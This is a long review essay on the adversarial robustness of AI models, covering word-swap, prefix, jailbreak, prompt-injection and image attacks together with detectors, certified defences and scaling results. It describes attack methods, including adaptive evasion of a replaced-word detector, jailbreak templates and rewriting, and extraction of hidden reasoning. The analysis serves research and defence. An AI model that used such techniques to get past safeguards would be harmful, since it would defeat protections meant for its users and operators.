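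In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to train a BERT model that proposes replacement tokens. During training, the attacker altered texts at random positions and received a reward equal to the drop in the victim model's confidence in the correct label. When it attacks, it ranks the tokens by importance, changes at most three, and tries up to 40 candidates for each.

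GAversary attacked classifiers of film reviews and news items, whereas RL-ATTACK attacked classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI). WordCNN is an older and simpler classifier than BERT.

| Attack | Victim and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average queries | Share of text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAversary | WordCNN, film reviews | 76.8% | 5.8% | 92 | 21% |
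| GAversary | BERT, film reviews | 84.2% | 19.5% | 133 | 21% |
| GAversary | WordCNN, news | 91.6% | 56.9% | 204 | 13% |
| GAversary | BERT, news | 95.1% | 73.2% | 218 | 12% |
| RL-ATTACK | BERT, SNLI | not reported | 2.0% | 13 | 5% |
| RL-ATTACK | BERT, MNLI | not reported | 0.9% | 15 | 3% |

GAversary's success rate on film reviews was 92% against WordCNN and 77% against BERT. Against BERT on news it was only 23%, even though the news items were about twice as long and so gave the attacker more words to change. A news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, and replacing one word in eight leaves most of them in place.

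Most of the damage from RL-ATTACK came from its search rather than its learning. With an untrained BERT proposing the replacements, the same search reduced accuracy to 5.7% on SNLI and 3.0% on MNLI.

All of the attacked models are small classifiers, and none of the results in the table show that a current frontier model would mislabel the same texts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, but only on whether it would refuse harmful requests, which it mostly did. They left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because providers might ban accounts that send such requests. That reason doesn't apply to labelling film reviews or pairs of ordinary sentences, so researchers could run those tests on frontier models.

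Small tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Gidatkar and colleagues report that an attack on RoBERTa had a success rate of 0%, which they describe as complete resilience. The attack was tried on only seven of the 20 texts, because RoBERTa had misclassified the other 13 before they were altered. With no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 35%. In another of their tests, BERT's accuracy on unaltered text was 48% on a task with two possible labels, which is worse than guessing.

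### Irrelevant sentences and a reasoning model

The best-known recent attack on a stronger model adds a sentence to a maths problem without changing the problem itself. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used it against DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. R1 was among the strongest openly available models when it was released in January 2025, but current ones are much stronger.

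R1 is slow and expensive to query, so the researchers searched on a cheaper surrogate, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o rewrote each problem, a second prompt checked that the meaning had not changed, V3 answered it, and a judge model compared the answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. The search found rewrites that V3 answered wrongly for 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved, or 35%. R1 got 114 of those 574 rewritten problems wrong.

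They then checked R1's 114 errors by hand. Only 60% of the rewritten problems still meant the same as the original, and R1's answer really was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 valid attacks, roughly 10% of the 574 problems and 3% of the original 1,618.

From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues picked out three sentences that don't depend on the problem and added them to 225 new ones. One is general advice about saving money, one is a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asks whether the answer could be around a certain number. This is how much each multiplied the error rates of R1 and of a smaller model trained on its outputs:

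| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Remark about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| At least one of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the abstract, the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in these results it had no effect on R1 and only a small effect on the other model.

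The headline figure, a tripling of R1's errors from 1.5% to 4.5%, comes from the last row, which gives the model three chances to fail by counting a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If the model fails 1.5% of single attempts and its errors are independent, three attempts without any added sentence would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so three plain attempts would probably produce fewer failures than this, and the added sentences may have caused some of the increase. But the single-sentence rows are the fairer measure, and with 225 problems, the rise from 1.5% to 4.5% amounts to about seven extra failures.

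The suggested number isn't really irrelevant either, since a person might take it as a hint. As printed, the example from Rajeev and colleagues shows the added question turning a wrong answer into the right one. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. The model's answer for Bob's weight changes from 171.43 to 160. But 160 is correct, since Jim then weighs 40 and 160 − 120 = 40, a quarter of Bob's weight. Perhaps the two answers are in the wrong order, or the answer key was wrong.

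The effect on length is easier to see. With an added sentence, 28% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as before, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 17% for o3-mini. Some responses would have been longer anyway, because the length of these models' reasoning varies between runs. But whoever runs the model pays for every token it writes, so an attacker could raise costs without causing any wrong answers.

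### Random and optimised prefixes on the same models

A search is worthwhile only if it finds changes that do more damage than random ones. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared searched and random changes on the same small models. Some of these models write out their reasoning in words, as R1 does. Others are latent reasoning models, which reason in a few internal vectors and write only the answer.

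The researchers put three kinds of text in front of school maths problems: five random tokens, one of 30 fixed factual sentences containing a number (such as the number of days in April), and five tokens optimised for that problem with 30 rounds of GCG. The table compares the factual sentences with the optimised tokens on GSM8K. CODI is built on the Llama model in the first row, and CoLaR on the DeepSeek model in the second.

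| Model | Clean accuracy | Correct answers kept, factual sentence | Correct answers kept, optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion (reasons in words) | 40.7% | 73% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5 billion (reasons in words) | 77.3% | 86% | 79% |
| CODI (reasons in vectors) | 56.0% | 64% | 7% |
| CoLaR (reasons in vectors) | 27.3% | 32% | 1% |

Random tokens damaged the latent models less than the factual sentences did, but the two kinds of prefix had similar effects on the models that reason in words.

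The search leaves CODI with almost none of its correct answers, while the Llama model it came from keeps most of its own. Judging by the factual sentences alone, CODI is only slightly more fragile than Llama.

Numbers explain part of CODI's weakness. They appeared in about 70% of the prefixes that the search found for CODI, but in fewer than 1% of those for Llama. When the researchers limited the prefix to three tokens and excluded numbers, CODI solved 26% of the problems, compared with 8% when the search could use any token. A number placed before a maths problem might look like part of the problem, so the researchers used another model, Qwen3.5-4B, to check whether each prefix could change the correct answer. It judged that almost none could, but no person checked its judgments, and Qwen3.5-4B is a small model.

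None of the text models in this comparison had more than about 2 billion parameters. The gap between the effects of random and optimised changes may be quite different in a frontier model, and the difference between Llama and CODI shows that this gap can't be predicted from a test with random changes.

### Whether the altered text still means the same

Critics object that many successful search attacks are not adversarial examples, because the changes altered the correct answer or made the text stop making sense. Searching makes this problem worse because it keeps any change that lowers the model's confidence, and one of the surest ways to lower its confidence that a review is positive is to make the review less positive.

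The printed examples support the critics. One film review praises "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". BAE, an older attack that Singh and colleagues used for comparison, replaced "powerful" with "short", which removes the praise. GAversary replaced "dramatic" with "whopping". In a news item, a third attack changed the day of a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday, which keeps the topic the same but makes the report false.

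People did not check the results of either 2026 attack on classifiers. Both studies report a similarity score from a program that compares the meanings of two texts. For GAversary, the score averaged between 0.83 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. However, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with names, because words such as "Melbourne" and "Sydney" appear in similar contexts without being interchangeable. RL-ATTACK's scores were lower, from 0.65 to 0.73. Its reward could include similarity, but similarity had a weight of zero in the version that produced these results.

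Word replacements have often proved invalid when people checked them. Hauser and colleagues estimated that at least 96% of the attacks they studied failed to preserve the meaning, and only about 10% of the texts generated for AdvGLUE passed its filters. In the study of DeepSeek R1, 60% of the apparent successes were valid. The reviews that Pruthi and colleagues showed to people suggest that small spelling changes preserve the meaning much more often. If only a tenth of GAversary's successes against BERT on film reviews were valid, its success rate would be about 8% rather than 77%. The true figure is unknown, and a search that rejected invalid changes could look for valid ones instead.

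How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A spammer only needs a message that gets through the filter and that the recipient can understand, so an inexact or clumsy paraphrase is good enough. But if people would also call an altered review negative, a model's negative label isn't evidence that capable models misunderstand text that people understand.

### Detecting replaced words

Clumsy wording also gives defenders something to look for. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used a version of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learned during training to spot words that another model had replaced. Their detector works as follows:

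1. ELECTRA picks out the five tokens that look most out of place.
2. The detector hides them and sends the text to the classifier again.
3. If the classifier's confidence in its first answer has changed by more than about 30 percentage points, the detector flags the text as an attack.

The idea is that the classifier's answer on an attacked text depends on a few carefully chosen words, so hiding them should change the answer, whereas hiding the oddest words in an ordinary text makes little difference. In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier's answer changed from science and technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). Hiding the suspicious tokens changed it back to science and technology (96%).

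The detector caught between 96% and 100% of the texts altered by four word-replacement attacks on BERT, at a setting where it also flagged 10% of unaltered texts. It needs two queries to the classifier and processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds. It caught nearly all the texts even from an attack with extra rules for grammar and fluency, so rules meant to keep altered text natural evidently don't remove all traces of the changes.

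With a false alarm rate of 10%, if 10 texts in every 10,000 are attacks, the detector will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,000 innocent texts, so only about 1% of its warnings will be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The detection rates cover only four known attacks and may not hold for others, including typos and added sentences, which don't replace words.

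### Guarantees against a list of synonyms

Certified robustness provides a stronger guarantee by proving that no allowed change to a particular text can alter the model's label. The defender first decides which changes to allow, usually by listing up to eight replacements for each word. A 20-word sentence then has as many as 9^20 versions (about 12 billion billion), which is too many to test. The defender instead calculates a limit on how far the allowed changes can move the model's scores.

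Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, give this limit:

change in a score ≤ Σ M_j × |δ_j| + ½ × Σ T_jk × |δ_j| × |δ_k|

Here δ_j is the change in the j-th number of the input, which consists of the words' vectors. M_j is the steepest slope the score can have in that direction, and T_jk limits the score's curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change. With a single input number, M = 2, T = 4 and a change of 0.1, the score can move by at most 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. If the correct label's score leads every other label's score by more than the two scores' maximum changes combined, no allowed replacement can change the answer. Bouri and colleagues train the model to keep M and T small.

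The second part of the formula does not strengthen the guarantee. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself, and adding the curvature only makes it looser. Keeping the curvature small may still help the model in practice, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

Bouri and colleagues tested the models against three search attacks. They describe the results as certified accuracy, but the experiments don't measure certificates. One classifier, which sorted questions into ten topics, kept 90.7% of its correct answers under one of these attacks, compared with 4.9% after ordinary training. But its accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 72.6% to 63.3%, so it got only about 57% of all questions right under attack.

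This also casts doubt on the claim that the method beats an earlier one by 23.4 points. Bouri and colleagues list the earlier method at 67.3% accuracy under the same attack. For every older defence in their comparison, accuracy under attack is below clean accuracy, as we would expect if those figures count all questions rather than only those first answered correctly. If they do, the earlier method did about 10 points better than the new one.

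Even a sound certificate covers only the replacements on its list, so it doesn't cover typos or extra sentences. The list can also contain replacements that change the meaning. If it treats "Thursday" as a synonym of "Wednesday", the certificate guarantees that the model will ignore a difference that sometimes matters. Bouri and colleagues derived their limits for two older types of network and for classifiers small enough to train on a single graphics card, which are very different from frontier models.

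### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack helps to show whether a defence has made the model robust or has only sent the search to the wrong place. Against a detector, for example, the attacker could look for the text with the highest value of

probability of the wrong label − λ × detector's suspicion

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about going unnoticed. The search would then reject "battalion" in favour of a word that both misleads the classifier and looks natural to ELECTRA.

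Zhu, Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector. They took their attacked texts from an existing collection, in which each attack stopped as soon as the label changed. Such texts are only just past the point where the label changes, so hiding a few words brings the right answer back. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep changing the text until the wrong answer no longer depended on any five tokens. This would take more queries and might fail on short texts, but we can't tell how often it would work from tests in which the attacker ignores the detector.

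The defence that limits slopes and curvature might block search attacks without removing the damaging replacements they look for. Most of these attacks follow small changes in the model's confidence, and the defence makes the confidence change less from one wording to the next. Researchers could check for this with attacks that use only the final label. In the comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, such attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 1.3%, using 1,000 queries per text instead of 13. A company therefore can't make its classifier safe by hiding the confidence scores, although doing so makes attacks slower and easier to notice.

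A fair test therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and raises the number of queries until extra ones stop helping. People then need to check the successful attacks, because a search that has to get past a strong defence is even more likely to find changes that alter the meaning. A detection rate always needs such a test, but a valid certificate doesn't need one for the replacements on its list, since the proof covers every attacker who uses only those.

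## How robustness changes with model size, training and reasoning time

To test whether making a model more capable also makes it more robust to attacks, researchers have compared models of different sizes and given the same model more time to reason. They have also measured how much training a model on attacks improves its robustness, since such training is a deliberate safety measure rather than a by-product of capability.

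### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues compared ten Pythia models, which share a design and training data and range from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. They also tested versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 14 billion. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and training it on 20,000 labelled examples. Then they used GCG to find ten tokens that would flip a correct answer when added to the end of the input.

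This avoids much of the dispute about synonyms, because an automated notice about a failed download is still not spam if ten nonsense words follow it. The researchers also checked a sample of the attacked texts by hand. On the spam task, the smallest Pythia model scored at least 98.0% on clean emails and the largest at least 99.0%, so differences in robustness don't simply reflect skill at the task.

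On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength, a task that asks which of two words is longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on film reviews and on picking the less harmful of two conversations, but not on spam. The theorem linking capacity to robustness would suggest a steadier improvement.

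One test measured how often safety-trained Qwen2.5 models kept refusing harmful requests under attack, and robustness rose with every increase in size. Howe and colleagues think larger models are more robust here because they learn more from each safety example. That is plausible, but refusing requests is also a different task from classifying text, so the test can't isolate the effect of safety training.

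Extra computation helped the attacker much more predictably than extra size helped the defender. The researchers modelled the relationship as

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) = c × κ^a

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and c and a are constants that depend on the model and task. Suppose a is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With ten times the computation, it would succeed about 9% of the time, with a hundred times 50%, and with a thousand times 91%. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the attacker stopped early.

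### Reward models and faulty reasoning steps

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three strong reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Most of their attacks edited a bad answer until it outscored a good one. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. Another attack inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and counted as a success if the score went up. Its success rate rose with model size.

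These models differed in more than size, since the 8-billion-parameter model started from Llama 3.1 and the other two from Llama 3.2. Still, the result shows that a larger and more accurate reward model isn't necessarily more robust.

Size seems to protect models much more in a study of faulty reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. Some of the partial solutions contained a mistake, such as 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o mini continued from the 54 and got the problem wrong. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 40 − 7 = 89 as a typo and reached the right answer.

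These are the results for the open models, whose sizes are public:

| Model | Parameters | Points lost to an arithmetic error | Points lost to changed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 58 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 35 | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 29 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 3 | 7 |
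| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 6 | 6 |

Aravindan and Kejriwal fitted a straight line to the results for all 13 models. For arithmetic errors, each tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 19 percentage points in the share of accuracy a model kept. The rise was 6.5 points for changed units and 0.6 points for irrelevant extra steps, which did almost no harm to begin with.

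The line depends partly on guesses about model size, because companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models. The researchers assumed 500 billion parameters for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.2 trillion for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 2 trillion for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2, the largest by these estimates, lost 7 points to arithmetic errors, while Haiku lost 4 and the other two lost none.

Results for the open models suggest that robustness does not improve linearly with size. The drop caused by arithmetic errors shrinks from 58 points at 3 billion parameters to 5 at 109 billion, but robustness does not improve with size among the four largest models. With only 100 problems for each kind of error, the differences among those four could be due to chance.

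The results for changed units are also hard to interpret. If a question asks how long something takes without naming a unit, an answer in seconds isn't wrong, but the scoring may have counted it as an error.

These tests didn't include a search for the most damaging mistake, so they show only that large models are good at detecting random arithmetic errors.

### Training on attacks

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers on attacks, in repeated rounds:

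1. Attack the current version of the model and add 200 attacked texts, with their correct labels, to a pool.
2. Train the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some clean.
3. Attack the updated model with a slightly stronger search, and start again.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Increasing model size alone improved robustness much less, and less consistently.

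Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning they needed fewer attacked examples than smaller ones to become equally robust. But they were less compute-efficient, because each example takes more computation to process. The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so even if it needed only a tenth as many examples, training it would take about 150 times as much computation.

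This robustness needs to carry over to other attacks, because developers rarely know in advance which ones a model will face. Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token at a time. When the attacker put the GCG tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put them at the start, no model was reliably protected.

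Tamber and colleagues found similar limits when they trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model against different attacks. Their attacker could take up to 512 steps and try 256 versions of the text at each one. These are the attack success rates:

| Trained against | Simple letter and word edits | Tokens chosen by gradient | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
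| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-chosen tokens | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on inserted sentences made the model almost immune to them but left it vulnerable to the other attacks. Combining several kinds of training worked best overall, but edits and swaps still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Natural-looking swaps remained almost as successful as before. Some of those successes may not be model errors, since a swap that corrects a mistake in a bad answer should raise its score.

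The success rates also understate the improvement. Against simple edits, the combined training raised the average number of attack steps from 98 to 276. If attackers had been limited to far fewer steps, the defence would have looked much stronger. When Tamber and colleagues repeated one of their tests with a smaller search, the measured drop in attack success was much larger.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computation

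Since both sides benefit from more computation, Howe and colleagues asked which benefits more. For each amount of adversarial training, they estimated how much computation an attacker would need for a 2% success rate on a single input. They plotted the two amounts against each other with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On such a plot, a straight line with slope s means that

attack computation needed = k × (training computation)^s

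where k is a constant for each model.

The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attack success rate would rise if both sides doubled their compute. If the slope were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 1.4 times as much compute to keep the same success rate after the defender doubled the training. After ten doublings, the defender would be using about 1,000 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker only 32 times as much.

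The slope describes only how each side's compute grows, so the attacker may still use more compute in total. The defender trains the model once to protect every input, while the attacker in this calculation has to use more compute for each input.

Howe and colleagues think defenders could still gain the advantage in the long run because developers can also increase model size. On their plot, the lines for larger models are higher, which means that a larger model takes more compute to attack than a smaller one given the same amount of training. If that continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

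Some of this advantage comes from scale alone. A model ten times as large needs about ten times as much compute for each training step and each attack step. If the numbers of steps stay the same, both sides' compute rises by the same factor and neither gains. The defender gains only if attacking a larger model also takes more steps.

Larger Pythia models took more steps to attack even before adversarial training, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps. Adversarial training preserved the advantage larger models started with but did not increase it. The long-run argument therefore depends on the effect of size alone, which varied by task.

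### Counting the cost of a jailbreak

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, also measure robustness by what an attack costs. They study jailbreaks, and their main measure is the average computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They count it in teraFLOPs, each of which is a trillion arithmetic operations. One of their attacks is GCG. Another, which they call a template attack, needs no search and simply puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises at random. They tried both on three sizes of Qwen2.5:

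| Parameters | GCG, cost | GCG, success within 10 steps | Templates, cost | Templates, success within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

GCG needs 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while template attacks need only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects much better against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little.

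Measuring the attacks by compute exaggerates this difference. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and most of GCG's computation grows in proportion to size, so most of the 20-fold increase arises because each step takes more compute. The compute for a template attempt includes running an 8-billion-parameter judge that checks whether the answer is harmful, and the judge takes about the same compute whichever model is attacked. The success rates avoid this problem and still support the conclusion, but less dramatically, falling by 26 points for GCG and 5 for templates.

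An attacker can also save computation by searching on a small model and reusing the resulting text on a larger one. Text that GCG had optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model got harmful answers from Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times its size, for 15% of requests. Using more computation for the search soon stopped improving transfer to the larger model.

The order of training matters too. Tulu 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of its training. These are the attack success rates within ten steps. In the rewriting attack, another language model keeps revising the request after seeing the target's replies:

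| Last stage of training | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitating good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Learning which answers people prefer | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

All three attacks became more successful after the second stage, so the final version was not the safest.

Even training aimed at safety can have mixed effects. Rewriting attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the original Qwen3-4B and 75% of the time against a version trained with safety-focused reinforcement learning. Template attacks worked about equally well on both, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything in the training.

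### Giving a model longer to reason

Giving a model more time to reason is the most promising way to make it more robust without training it on attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much computation two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spent on reasoning before they answered. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks.

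In one set of tests, the prompt told the model to solve a maths problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote up to 25 attempts, learning from each failure. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened when a web page contained instructions to output a particular word.

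A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't do the extra multiplication. With more reasoning, the attack succeeded more often as the model became able to follow the attacker's instructions, then less often as it got better at recognising that it should ignore them.

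Longer reasoning didn't help when it was unclear what the model should do. In one test, the attacker could rewrite a harmful request in any way that might still get useful information. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information, and succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues don't consider this a failure of robustness, because answering the rewritten question may not break any rule. The automatic grader still compared the answer with the original harmful request.

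Forty people tried to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest of five reasoning levels to 22.6 at the highest, with 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the three levels in between. People still succeeded at every level. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

These gains depend on more than capability. Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs: to tell instructions from other text, to have clear rules, to know those rules, and to apply them in unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that reasoning helps with the last but don't address the other three. The models got their rules from the prompt in the maths tests and from safety training when handling harmful requests. More reasoning wouldn't help a model that had no rules from either source.

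More reasoning doesn't always make the same model more robust. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of typical length. The model may have been stuck in unproductive loops, or difficult inputs may have caused both the long reasoning and the mistakes. An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning, and o1-mini was clearly vulnerable to this.

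Most of these attacks add instructions or examples rather than slightly change the question, so they are closer to prompt injection than to typos. Reasoning may help less against typos. They reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning on than with it off, although that difference is based on few questions.

### When the reasoning is visible or can trigger actions

OpenAI's tests assumed that the attacker sees only the final answer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens without that assumption in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and controlled the length of the reasoning directly, setting limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they made it answer.

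When they judged only the final answers, their results agreed with OpenAI's. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B correctly ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. It also protected a secret contained in its prompt around 80% of the time, up from 60%. Longer reasoning made little difference to harmful requests, which Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the time regardless of reasoning length.

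The trend reversed when the reasoning itself was judged. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of the injected content fell from about 90% to below 20%. Protection of secrets fell by about 60%.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability argument. If every token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, then over L tokens

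probability of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The reversal is partly a result of how robustness was measured. Nothing the model writes later can remove a harmful token, so longer reasoning can only add failures. A model that works through a malicious instruction and then rejects it could count as failing in its reasoning even though its answer counts as a success.

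How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who injects instructions usually cares about the final output, so the sharp fall in robustness to prompt injection may have little practical effect. But if a password or dangerous instructions appear in visible reasoning, the attacker can read them there, even if the model refuses to give them in its final answer.

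Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models can use tools while they reason. If a model sends an email halfway through, reaching a better conclusion later can't undo that. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models they could call outside programs while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% of cases with a limit of 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the result shows that the risk is possible but not how large it is in actual products.

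Attackers may also be able to extract a model's hidden reasoning. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues describe, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least 10 times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Whether reasoning helps only models that are already robust

OpenAI's weakest result involved images altered to fool other models. The attacks succeeded against a version of o1 46% of the time with little reasoning and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning shown. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes as an explanation that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. By this account, more reasoning won't help if the attack has badly distorted the model's representation of the input.

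They compared three related image models with no, light and extensive adversarial training. In one experiment, the attacker changed the pixels step by step until the model gave a wrong answer about an object, such as calling a round ball a cube. The researchers added computation by putting a defensive sentence in the prompt and repeating it. These are the average numbers of steps that a strong attack needed:

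| Adversarial training | Without the sentence | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

When the researchers cut the maximum pixel change to a quarter of its original size, the lightly trained model benefited more, and its average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. This fits the hypothesis, because a smaller change leaves the image closer to the training data.

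Whether computation caused the benefit is less clear. The printed example gives away the correct answer, because the defensive sentence says that the ball is round and the prompt tells the model to trust the text over the image. Adding the sentence once produced the largest gain for the extensively trained model. Repeating it four more times raised the average by another 12.4 steps, which is within the margin of error for a test with 12 combinations of image and question.

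A second experiment used ordinary written reasoning and 200 attacked photos. With reasoning, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the extensively trained one. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the last two gains were statistically significant at their chosen threshold. But the three gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 photos, and the differences between them are small enough that they could easily be chance.

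Results from two much larger models support the hypothesis better. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 63.5% to 68.5% on clean photos, but only from 27.0% to 27.5% on attacked ones. It raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B by 10.5 points on clean photos and 5 points on attacked ones. Neither size nor reasoning made up for the models' lack of adversarial training.

However, that training lowered accuracy on clean photos. The extensively trained model scored 72.5% with reasoning, while the one without adversarial training scored 82.0%. McDonald and colleagues therefore suggest adversarial training mainly for models used in security, rather than for every model.

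## Small changes to images shown to multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. In tests published in September 2026, slightly altered photos made ten leading models describe something quite different 77% of the time on average. The searches for damaging text changes described earlier succeeded far less often against a strong model.

### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

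A digital photo stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Researchers limit an attacker by setting a pixel budget, the most that any of these numbers may change. A budget of 16/255 lets a red value of 120 become anything from 104 to 136, a shift of up to about 6% of the full range in either direction. Budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 make the change harder to see but give the attacker fewer possible changes to choose from.

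Pixel values can change in tiny steps, so gradients guide the search accurately and the attacker doesn't need trial runs like GCG's. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which way to adjust each pixel value, adjust them all at once, cut back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. The tiny changes add up, as they did in the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs.

Images also give the attacker far more possible inputs than text does. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023 in which an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up as much of the input as 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such images, but only 10^128 texts of 32 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even if the attacker changes each colour value in a given photo by at most 16/255 of its range,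 there can be around 10^228,000 images.

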